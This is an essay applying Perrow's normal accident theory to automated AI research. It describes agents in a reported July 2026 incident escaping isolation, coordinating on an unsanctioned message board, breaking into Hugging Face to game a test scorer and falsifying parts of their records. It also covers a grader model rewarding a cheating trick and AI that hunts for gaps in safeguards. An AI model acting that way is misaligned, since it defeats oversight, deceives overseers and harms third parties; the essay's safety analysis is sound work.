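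Researchers cannot tell what a trained model will do by inspecting its parameters, so they rely on test scores and samples of its output, much as reactor operators rely on gauges. Perrow called this indirect information. People overseeing a fully automated pipeline would have even less direct information, because they would often be reading an AI's summary of those scores.

The last mark is a poorly understood process. Perrow contrasted assembly, in which workers can see the parts go together, with transformation, as in a chemical reactor, where "we generally know what works, but sometimes do not know why". Training a model is a transformation. Automation might lead to a better understanding of training, but the AI systems could have that understanding without the people responsible for them sharing it. Williams and Yampolskiy note, following Perrow, that a process that looks complex to a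 novice can become linear to an experienced operator. An automated pipeline might therefore be fairly linear for the AI systems that run it even if people cannot understand it.

Human-led AI research already has most of these features of complexity, and full automation would strengthen several of them. The claim that the pipeline is complex is easier to accept than the claim that it is tightly coupled.

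### Marks of tight coupling

Coupling is a closer question. The table compares the two kinds of research on Perrow's marks.

| Mark of tight coupling | Human-led AI research | Fully automated pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| No delay possible | Work often waits for reviews, meetings and weekends | Work could wait, but no step needs a person before it continues |
| Fixed sequence | Teams reorder experiments freely, though a large training run has a set order | Depends on the software; the order could stay flexible |
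| One route to the goal | Many routes, and different teams favour different ones | Many routes, but copies of one model may favour the same few |
| Little slack | Chips are scarce, but staff can move between projects | Chips are scarce, and the system can keep them busy all day |
| Safeguards and substitutes only where designers put them | Many are accidental, such as a colleague who doubts a result | Mostly those that designers thought of in advance |

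Several features keep even a fully automated pipeline loosely coupled. Training software regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, so engineers can go back to an earlier one if a run goes wrong. They can also repeat a run with the same or nearly the same data and settings to see whether an odd result returns, which nobody can do with a reactor accident. Jobs also queue for computing power, which gives people a chance to inspect them before they run.

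Most importantly, people can cancel a run. A cancelled training run wastes money and then does nothing more, unlike the core at Three Mile Island, which stayed hot after its chain reaction had stopped. However, cancelling a run does not retrieve data that has already been sent elsewhere or undo changes that agents have made to other systems.

These features give people opportunities to stop, but somebody still has to use them. Perrow observed that loosely coupled systems often recover through luck and improvisation, and that their designers, relying on this, tend to leave out even quite obvious safety devices. Human-led research has many such chances to recover. For example, when a researcher goes on holiday, the colleague who picks up the work may ask why the numbers look so good. Because nobody designed this as a safeguard, people are unlikely to plan a replacement for it when AI takes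 over the work.

A company chooses how fast its research pipeline runs and where it stops, unlike the speed of a nuclear reaction, which is set by physics. A fully automated pipeline could therefore be loosely coupled if its owner added a delay after each new model. But the owner would have a reason not to add delays, since tight coupling is usually the cheapest way to run a system and gets the most work through it.

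### One flawed score, three models

An invented example shows what the speed changes. A company tests each new model by asking it to write programs and checking whether they produce the right results, but a program can also pass by printing the expected result without doing the calculation. Model 1 passes 80% of the tasks, but it used this trick on 10% of the tasks, so it really solved only 70%. Another version, trained differently, passes 75% without using the trick. The company chooses model 1 because its test score is higher.

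Model 1 then writes practice programs for model 2 and grades model 2's attempts. Model 1 gives credit for the trick, so model 2 learns to use it more. Model 2's published score is 86%, up from 80% for model 1, but its honest score is 66%. Model 3 learns from model 2 in the same way and ends up with a published score of 91% and an honest score of 59%. Each model is worse than the one before, although its published score is higher.

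Suppose first that five weeks pass between models and a researcher reads a random sample of 50 of the programs with which model 1 passed the test. One in eight of its passes is false, so the sample should contain about six false passes. The chance that it contains none is 0.875⁵⁰, or roughly 1 in 800. The researcher notices that some programs contain no calculation and takes two weeks to work out what happened. The team repairs the test, runs it again on the saved versions and switches to the rival. The company loses two weeks and a model. Human review helps here only because somebody reads the programs; a reviewer who looked only at the scores would approve all three models.

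Now suppose each model takes eight hours and nobody reviews anything, so all three exist within a day. If an engineer notices something odd the next morning and needs the same two weeks to explain it, the pipeline can produce another 42 models in the meantime. The engineer could stop it, but has little reason to while the score keeps rising. Going back to a checkpoint also requires knowing how far back to go, and it doesn't remove any code, data and tests that the later models have written into shared systems.

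The number of models built on an undiagnosed error is roughly

*time to diagnose the error ÷ time to build a model*,

which is 0.4 in the slow case and 42 in the fast one. This puts a number on the comparison with human thinking time that *Book Review Normal Accidents* uses to define tight coupling. Eight hours is unrealistic for training a large model from scratch, which takes weeks or months, but more plausible for further training of an existing one.

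A defender of automation could answer that the comparison should use the speed of whoever reviews the work, human or AI. If AI reviewers can diagnose the error in ten minutes, the ratio falls well below one again, and the fast pipeline is more loosely coupled than the slow one. This argument works if the reviewers can detect the error, but in the example they could not, because the grader had learned the same trick as the model it was grading. Fast AI review loosens the coupling only if the reviewers' errors are independent of the errors they are supposed to catch.

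### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

The best evidence about large numbers of research agents comes from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, many communicated with each other, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

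Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards and could not query the model mainly responsible, an unreleased internal research model.

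The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents had already worked out answers that would have earned a pass. But they had read about the test online and expected the automatic scorer to check their method as well, so they looked for information about how the scorer worked. METR concluded that finding this information, more than stealing solutions, was the main motive for the attack. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check the method, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

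Like the operators at Three Mile Island, the agents acted on a false picture of the system. They shared that picture, and hundreds of them worked on the same mistaken problem. This is some evidence against the hope that AI operators will avoid human operators' errors by thinking faster.

The agents on the board soon organised themselves. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others delegated parts of theirs. Recruiters looked for agents that were unlikely to finish their own tasks and pressed them to run risky experiments for everyone's benefit. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Some refused, and a few tried to hinder the others. OpenAI describes one agent that noted in its written reasoning that the next step was unauthorised. It then treated another agent's go-ahead, posted with a six-minute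 deadline, as permission, although nobody had designed a way for one agent to override another's doubts.

Several failures had to combine for this to happen. The test contained impossible tasks, and the supposedly isolated agents all used one internal service. Earlier training had rewarded similar kinds of cheating. OpenAI was not running its systems for monitoring models' reasoning on these tests. Staff had also seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not recognise the significance of this. By 4 July, heavy agent activity had knocked out the shared service. The security team's response was sensible for the problem it thought it had. It closed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board. Testing resumed, and agents had a new board by 8 July.

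A combination like this has the form of a system accident, but OpenAI probably had not been careful enough for it to count as a normal accident. OpenAI says that if its current monitoring had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and that some early signs should have prompted a faster response. The incident is good evidence that large groups of research agents are interactively complex, but weaker evidence that a careful company would have had the same accident.

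The dates are mixed evidence of tight coupling. More than 50 agents had joined the new board within a few hours of its first message on 8 July. The attack peaked three days later, but OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July. Three days is a long time compared with the thirteen seconds at Three Mile Island, and somebody who was watching would have had time to respond. In Williams and Yampolskiy's terms, there was enough delay and the activity was observable, but people were not paying attention. People also did not cause the attack's growth or its decline. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face reported cutting off access the next day.

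Afterwards, OpenAI paused one kind of training for its latest models intended for release. At the end of August it was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind, at what it called significant cost and delay. A system whose processes could not wait could not be paused this way. But the pause came after the damage and depended on people with the authority to stop the work.

METR's investigators themselves had to rely on indirect information. They had about 1,300 very long records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, too many to read in six days, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the records. The falsifications METR found were small tests, and it could not rule out having missed others. People supervising a fully automated pipeline would depend on similar records, probably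 with less time to study them.

### Teams of agents that work as instructed

The July agents did many things nobody had asked for. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) found that agents that keep to their assignments can also produce a bad result together. The researchers gave the same job either to one AI agent or to a team of agents running on the same model. Each job had a safety goal and a business goal that could not both be met, so the experiment measured which goal the agents gave up, and by how much.

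In one job, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. In a test group of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Treating only 27 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so no program could meet both goals for this group. The team had a project manager, who divided the work, and eight coders, who each wrote one part and could not message each other. The researchers ran most versions about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

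Teams generally caught fewer cases than single agents. The share caught was 59 percentage points lower with Mythos Preview, the most capable model, 36 points lower with Claude Opus 4.7, 35 points lower with Opus 4.6, and only one to five points lower with the two weakest models. The gap did not always grow with capability. In a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a model's behaviour on its own nor its team's behaviour on a different job was a good guide to how a team of its copies would behave.

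Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem for somebody else. They had another Claude model read the agents' records. In teams, agents less often tested the finished program as a whole, less often discovered that it was missing sick patients, and less often tried to fix this when they did discover it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The explanation was weaker for the news job, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

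Several obvious remedies did not work reliably. A group chat helped some models but not others, and having agents review each other's work made little consistent difference, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone before dividing up the work. On the sepsis job, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent. Results were broadly similar in a third set of tests, in which agents wrote consulting proposals, although the gap between teams and single agents was clear mainly with an older model.

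This experiment bears directly on complexity, because the coders mostly did what they had been told and the harm came from how their parts fitted together. But the jobs were small, all the models came from one company, and a lower safety score partly reflects a choice between two goals that no program could both satisfy. The experiment didn't test coupling, since the work was under no time pressure. A remedy that required fairly few resources succeeded, which is some evidence that such accidents are not inevitable, at least where the designers already know which harm to look for.

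### Whether an AI's own aim counts as a failure

Many AI researchers worry most about a kind of accident that is not in Perrow's book, in which an AI system pursues an aim its developers did not intend and works around whatever stands in its way. Someone could object that this is not a system accident, because Perrow was writing about valves, gauges and tired operators, whose failures interact by chance. On this view, an AI that deliberately defeats a safeguard is doing something closer to sabotage, which a theory of accidents does not cover.

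One reply is that the aim is itself a failure of design. Perrow counted design among the things that can fail, along with equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and the environment. If developers train a model to do one thing and it learns to do another, the design is at fault, even if the model pursues the wrong aim very competently. The July incident fits this description fairly well. OpenAI found that attempts at complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that the training had then reinforced them. The agents' aim of passing the test by any means came from the pipeline they were part of.

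*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that accidents can happen when parts that are working properly interact in unsafe ways. This fits the sepsis teams, and would fit an AI whose aim was harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Including such accidents would revise Perrow's definition, however, which requires something to fail.

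Neither reply fully removes the difficulty. If one badly trained model could cause a disaster by itself, in a way its developers had foreseen, the disaster would be a component failure accident. It would still count on the policy chart, but the argument that complexity and coupling make it inevitable would no longer apply. The case for abandonment would then depend on whether developers can reliably give a model the aims they intend.

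An AI with its own aim also undermines the usual argument for layers of protection. If three safeguards each fail one time in a hundred, and fail independently, all three will fail together one time in a million. Perrow objected that hidden connections make such failures less independent than engineers suppose. An AI that searches for gaps makes them less independent still, because it keeps trying until it finds a moment when all three safeguards fail. Perrow's theory probably understates the danger of this kind of accident, because it assumes that nothing inside the plant is trying to get past the safeguards.

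## How much harm an accident in the pipeline could do

The equipment in an automated research pipeline is not especially dangerous. A data centre can burn or lose power, but it holds nothing like a reactor's core or a pesticide plant's tank of toxic gas. If the pipeline has catastrophic potential, it comes from what the models it produces, or the people who get hold of them, can do elsewhere.

Human researchers can produce dangerous models too. If they would have built the same ones a few years later, the danger comes from AI research in general, and giving up full automation would only postpone it. Supporting the second premise therefore requires a reason to think that automation itself adds to the harm. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, gave two in an August 2026 report. Automation could bring dangers sooner, perhaps much sooner, and it could reduce human oversight,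 which might make familiar dangers worse or create new ones.

Bringing a danger forward matters because defences take time to build. Suppose each new model can exploit weaknesses that take defenders three months to repair. If a new model arrives every six months, defenders are fully caught up half the time. If one arrives every week, they are always about thirteen models behind. The weekly models need not be more dangerous individually, but defenders are less prepared for each one. IFP gives the example of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was a marked jump in cybersecurity skill. In IFP's most worrying scenarios, jumps at least that large come every week or every day.

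Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research nonprofit, similarly argues in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that going slowly matters most in the period when the most extreme risks emerge, and automation would shorten that period. The pipeline's catastrophic potential therefore depends partly on how fast its owner chooses to run it, whereas the amount of radioactive material in a reactor's core doesn't depend on who operates it.

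### Three routes to mass harm

IFP describes three ways faster progress and weaker oversight could lead to serious harm. One is that dangerous capabilities arrive before the defences against them. AI models can already design working viral genomes, and they do much better than human virologists on questions about troubleshooting complex laboratory procedures. In fields like this, an attacker may use a new capability long before anyone has a countermeasure, and faster research would leave even less time to prepare one.

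Another is loss of control, in which models improve faster than a company's means of monitoring and restraining them. IFP cites the July 2026 incident at OpenAI and says that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less complex ones. The danger would be greater if a company put a model with harmful tendencies in full charge of developing its successors. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which could profit from ignoring this warning.

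The remaining route to harm is concentration of power. A company whose research speeds up might keep its best models for itself, while the public used much weaker ones. It could then gain a large economic advantage, or an advantage in hacking or persuasion. IFP calls this speculative, though it notes that companies have often used such imbalances to do widespread harm.

Only loss of control is clearly an accident in Perrow's sense. Concentration of power would usually result from a pipeline doing what its owners wanted, and Perrow's rule does not cover that. Dangerous capabilities can involve both misuse and accident, because someone who deliberately uses a model to make a virus may have obtained it through an accident. Suppose a company's automated tests miss the capability because the testers are copies of the model under test, and a fault in the release software then publishes the model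 with its safeguards switched off. That release would be a system accident, even if the attack that followed was deliberate. The case for putting automated research in the abandonment corner therefore has to rely on loss of control and on accidental releases.

In any of those cases, most of the victims would be bystanders. Even people who use a chatbot have not agreed to the dangers of the research behind it. Distance would give little protection. The gas at Bhopal killed people downwind of the plant, but software can be copied to another continent in seconds, and air travellers can carry a virus there.

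Future people are harder to fit into Perrow's scheme. An accident that killed everyone would prevent future generations from existing, rather than injuring them as radiation might, and philosophers disagree about whether that wrongs them. An accident that left survivors in a permanently damaged world would be closer to the harm he had in mind.

The incidents so far have been computer break-ins, which fall far short of a catastrophe on Perrow's chart. The fear is about what more capable models could do, so it depends heavily on how quickly an automated pipeline could produce them.

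### The feedback model

In a pipeline where AI does all the research, better software would let the same chips do more research, which would speed up the next improvement. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further one takes more work. Economists and forecasters compare these two effects using a single number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency has doubled when the same performance takes half the computing power.

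If *r* is 1.5, doubling all the research ever done yields one and a half doublings of efficiency. To get exactly one doubling, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), which is about 1.59. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 1.59 times as much work as the one before. However, the AI researchers doing that work are now twice as productive, because the last doubling improved them too. The time needed changes by a factor of 1.59 ÷ 2, or about 0.79. In general, each doubling takes

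2^((1 − *r*)/*r*)

times as long as the last. When *r* is above 1, this factor is below 1 and progress accelerates. When *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though AI is doing all the work. With an *r* of 0.7, for example, the factor is about 1.35.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. With an *r* of 1.5, the next three take about 4.8, 3.8 and 3 months. With an *r* of 0.7, they take about 8, 11 and 15 months. The table shows how long ten doublings take, which would make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

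| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times | About 9,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | About 27 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | About 3 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | About 26 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | About 15 months |

The model is too simple to take literally at either end. With an *r* of 1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into 29 months, which is impossible. Real software would approach some limit first, and *r* would fall as it did. At the other end, nobody would keep using the same chips for 9,000 years. A thousandfold gain in efficiency would be roughly like having a thousand times as many chips, and would not make a model a thousand times as dangerous.

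The lowest and highest values in the table come from the Forethought paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), in which Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range for *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. An intelligence explosion is the runaway progress that follows when *r* exceeds a threshold. The middle value is only slightly above that threshold, so a fairly small error in the estimate could change whether an explosion is expected. Eth and Davidson had earlier concluded from empirical evidence, in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

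Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If efficiency doubles every 12 months and inputs double every 18, *r* is 1.5. This method may overestimate *r* for an intelligence explosion, in which the supply of chips would hardly grow. Some techniques help large models much more than small ones, so a company that invents such a technique and then buys more chips will credit the technique with a gain that partly came from the chips.

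Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this objection. He thinks the correction is probably small, because companies are likely to measure their progress every few months, before their computing power has grown much. In his invented example, a year's gain in efficiency falls from about 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold when the company holds computing power fixed. Yet that would reduce an *r* of 1.2 to about 0.9, below the threshold of 1, so the case for an explosion still holds after the correction only if *r* starts comfortably above 1.

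### Computing power as a limit

A stronger objection is that automated researchers would need chips to run experiments as well as to think. Even a million capable agents would have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Ege Erdil, who co-founded a company that makes training data for automating software engineering, told Transformer that automating research effort would be useful but would not by itself bring enormous progress. Davidson called limited computing power the strongest objection to his own view.

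In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) guesses that AI is now multiplying labour at Anthropic about tenfold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. Cotra treats labour and experiments as equally important inputs, so that research output is proportional to the product of their square roots. If computing power grows no faster than before, making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra's guess is higher because faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. Staff at Anthropic informally report a twelvefold gain.

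The same assumption slows progress in the feedback model. If doubling AI labour raises research output only by a factor of √2, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2) times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if *r* is above 2. With an *r* of 1.5, ten doublings would take almost nine years instead of 26 months. The slowdown may be smaller in practice, because more efficient software also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. But that helps less if the important experiments have to be as large as the biggest models.

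*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) examines the same METR assessment. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled although the growth of its training compute did not speed up. This counts against the most extreme version of the objection, that extra labour hardly helps, but does not rule out the more moderate version that scarce chips would eventually cap progress at several times today's pace. Davidson considered the assessment real evidence for accelerating progress, but wrote that it "could still go either way".

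Data might be another limit. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. If large models behave similarly, an automated pipeline would need to keep finding or making better data, and some of that data may have to come from the outside world, only as fast as the outside world produces it. Davidson is less worried about data for AI research itself, because the companies produce much of it through their own work.

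### Whether AI progress is accelerating

If the feedback were strong, progress should already be speeding up as AI takes over more of the research. Some of the most direct evidence comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and the loss measures how badly they predict text they have not seen. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a recent model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics.

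Most of the fall came recently. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted lines to the OpenAI data. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

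It is less clear that AI caused the change. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use the computing power it had built up in the meantime. That would make the loss fall suddenly with little help from AI. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

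Pretraining loss also doesn't measure much of what makes models capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Capabilities can therefore improve quickly while the loss falls slowly, and a faster fall in the loss may not improve them equally fast.

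Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found that progress sped up on three of four benchmark measures. It became two to three times as fast with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. But those three measures rely mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, which gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools.

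The public scores show little sign of a second acceleration. The top score on Epoch AI's combined index was 144.6 at the end of March 2025, 150 in early August and 158.6 in early March 2026, a rise of about 15 points a year in both periods. IFP reported that Epoch AI's figures still showed no recent speed-up in August 2026.

METR's finding about Anthropic seems to conflict with this, but the company's progress could have sped up while the industry's best scores kept rising at the same rate. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026 that this is what happened. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. On this view, each company sped up once, and Anthropic may have got the benefits of large-scale reasoning training later. AI agents in 2024 were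 too weak to explain OpenAI's speed-up, so agents may not explain Anthropic's either.

This explanation cannot account for the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss because, as Kaplan points out, reinforcement learning does not affect that measure. A sceptic would need gw's explanation for OpenAI and nostalgebraist's for Anthropic. Both could be true, but needing two separate coincidences somewhat weakens the sceptical case. METR's contrary conclusion rests mainly on the redacted evidence, and its range for the overall speed-up is wide (1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz). AI is probably helping considerably, judging by the public evidence, but this does not establish that *r* is above the threshold, because a company could get a large, one-off gain from automation and then slow down again.

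### Institutions and the pace of effects

Even if models improve very fast, their effects on the world may come more slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will mostly determine how fast society is transformed. AI may find new drugs in days, for example, but companies still have to test them in clinical trials that take years. The argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which is unrelated to Perrow's use of the word.

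Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that success on checkable tasks shows that AI can do research. They see a growing gap between these tasks and open-ended ones. When they asked advanced agents to conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is some reason to expect that people will remain necessary for longer than trends in AI's programming and mathematics performance suggest. Better agents may do better, and the researchers plan to repeat the test regularly.

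Slow institutions would delay the benefits of AI more reliably than they would delay an accident. A hospital has to decide to use a new drug, whereas OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without anyone there choosing to let them in. Defences also depend on institutions, because software companies have to distribute fixes, customers have to install them, and regulators have to approve vaccines. If those processes stay slow while an automated pipeline speeds up, the gap between a danger and the defence against it widens.

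Physical obstacles limit the harm an accident can do. A model that can design a virus still needs a person or machine to make it, and a model cannot shut down equipment that has no network connection. If organisations are slow to put AI in charge of power grids or weapons, there will also be fewer ways for a failure to kill people. Kapoor and colleagues want society to become more resilient, which would strengthen these obstacles. Their view makes the most extreme forecasts less credible, but an accident that kills thousands remains plausible.

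### A worst case that nobody can calculate

Nuclear engineers could roughly estimate the worst case because they knew how much radioactive material a core contained, how the wind might carry it and how many people lived nearby. In 1957 the United States Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill about 3,400 people, and a later revision for larger reactors raised this to about 45,000. Both estimates relied on debatable assumptions, but critics could examine those assumptions and redo the calculations.

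No similar calculation exists for an automated research pipeline. Nobody knows what a much more capable model could do, so there is no equivalent of the quantity of material in the core. Transformer reports one estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, that automation would speed up progress by a factor of two to twenty. Davidson considered a thousandfold leap in capabilities within a year possible. Views about the harm are even further apart. Mowshowitz thinks very fast self-improvement would probably kill everyone, about eight billion people. Others who have studied the same evidence expect disruption that institutions can manage.

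The worst outcome that any informed person fears is a poor measure of potential harm, because it would put automated research at the far right of Perrow's chart along with every other technology about which someone could tell a frightening enough story. Waiting for proof of harm would be no better, because the proof might be the catastrophe itself. Perrow's treatment of gene splicing shows that he did not require a record of deaths.

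A more reasonable test is whether someone can describe a realistic path to the harm, step by step. For an accident that kills thousands of bystanders, several of the steps have already been observed. The agents in the July incident escaped their isolation and broke into another company, and other models have shown skill at designing viruses. Nobody has shown that these steps would combine into a disaster, but none of them requires an intelligence explosion. The path to human extinction contains more unobserved steps, and many of them depend heavily on *r*.

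This disagreement weakens Perrow's rule less than it appears to. His highest category was millions of deaths, so people who disagree about whether an accident could kill ten million or eight billion would still place the technology in much the same part of his chart. The disagreement that matters is whether an accident could kill thousands of bystanders or would only ever damage computers.

Automated research is therefore better shown on the chart as a wide band than as a point, stretching from near the chemical plants that Perrow chose to tolerate to beyond nuclear power. Good evidence that *r* was well below 1 would rule out much of the far end, but not an accident in which AI with capabilities only somewhat better than today's killed thousands.

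## Whether the danger can be engineered away

Air traffic control became safer because engineers and managers changed how it worked. Perrow recommended abandoning nuclear power because he doubted that any design or form of organisation would do the same for reactors. His rule would favour improving automated research if changes in design or organisation can make it safer, but the case for abandoning it is much stronger if they can't.

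### Safeguards that cause accidents

Engineers often protect a system with redundancy, such as a backup, an alarm or a second check, but Perrow thought this could not prevent every accident in a complex system. A 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the Columbia Journal of Environmental Law explains that a backup may itself break or be too weak for the accident, and that designers can prepare only for failures they have thought of. The Bhopal plant had a device to neutralise escaping gas, but the pressure exceeded its design limit. Another device sprayed a curtain of water 100 feet into the air, but the gas floated about 30 feet above it.

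Safeguards can also start accidents. In 1966, as Dulac and colleagues recount, a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, melting part of the core. *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* describes a false warning of a Soviet missile attack. The American warning system constantly sent command posts a test message to confirm that the line was open. The message was formatted like a real warning, but with the number of missiles set to zero. When a 46-cent chip failed, the zero changed to other numbers, and bomber crews started their engines.

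Some invented numbers illustrate how a plant can have too many safeguards. Suppose one dangerous fault arises each year, and each safeguard misses it one time in ten. There is also a 1% chance that something disables all the safeguards together, and each safeguard has a 0.5% chance of causing an accident itself. With *n* safeguards, the yearly chance of an accident is roughly

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1ⁿ + 0.005*n*.

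This comes to about 11% with one safeguard, 3.0% with two and 2.6% with three. A fourth raises it to 3.0% again.

In *Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan applied this reasoning to the extra guards that nuclear plants hired after the September 2001 attacks. He warned of failures that affect every guard at once, of "social shirking", in which guards leave the work to each other, and of overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that such arguments show only that managers must think carefully about the number of guards, and that more guards might still make a plant much safer. The second and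 third safeguards in the invented example are also well worth having.

Srinivasan and colleagues found that agent teams were prone to shirking, and AI reviewers may be too. A company that adds a fifth AI reviewer to its pipeline may therefore gain less than it expects.

### Central control and freedom to improvise

Perrow's other reason for pessimism was that tight coupling requires central control, which conflicts with the freedom to improvise that complexity requires. Only people at the top can see the whole system, but often only the operators closest to a strange combination of failures can work out what is happening. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow reports that risky systems usually err towards central control, because designers and managers prefer it. He saw no clear solution except a massive redesign that would make the systems less efficient.

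Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), describe a case where the conflict mostly disappears. On an American aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. The sailor doesn't need to know much about the rest of the system, because there is usually little other traffic and the aircraft can go round again. A pilot who goes round at a busy airport may come too close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Local freedom works best when it is limited to actions that are safe whatever else is happening.

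Stopping a training run nearly meets this condition. A company could let any employee or monitoring system stop a run, and require senior approval to restart it. The conflict is therefore milder in AI research than in a nuclear plant, which is still dangerous just after a shutdown. The conflict would become more severe if other organisations came to depend on the pipeline running, for example because its latest models were defending their networks.

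### High reliability theory

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and other researchers were more optimistic than Perrow. They studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, including two aircraft carriers and American air traffic control, and looked for what these had in common. They concluded that organisations can operate hazardous technology very safely if leaders put safety first, staff train constantly and learn from near misses, and people close to a problem have the authority to act. They also recommended redundancy. This view became known as high reliability theory.

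Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed it into five maxims, which *High reliability organizations* lists. One is to pay attention to weak signals of unexpected events. OpenAI failed to do this when it missed the significance of an agent's use of a message board before the July 2026 attack.

Leveson and colleagues object that the organisations in these studies were unusually easy to keep safe. Their staff had nearly complete technical knowledge of the work, and the technology changed slowly. Safety was their main purpose, or at least rarely conflicted with it. An aircraft carrier on a peacetime exercise can cancel flights in bad weather and lose very little. An AI company, by contrast, does not fully understand its models, changes them as fast as it can, and falls behind competitors when it stops.

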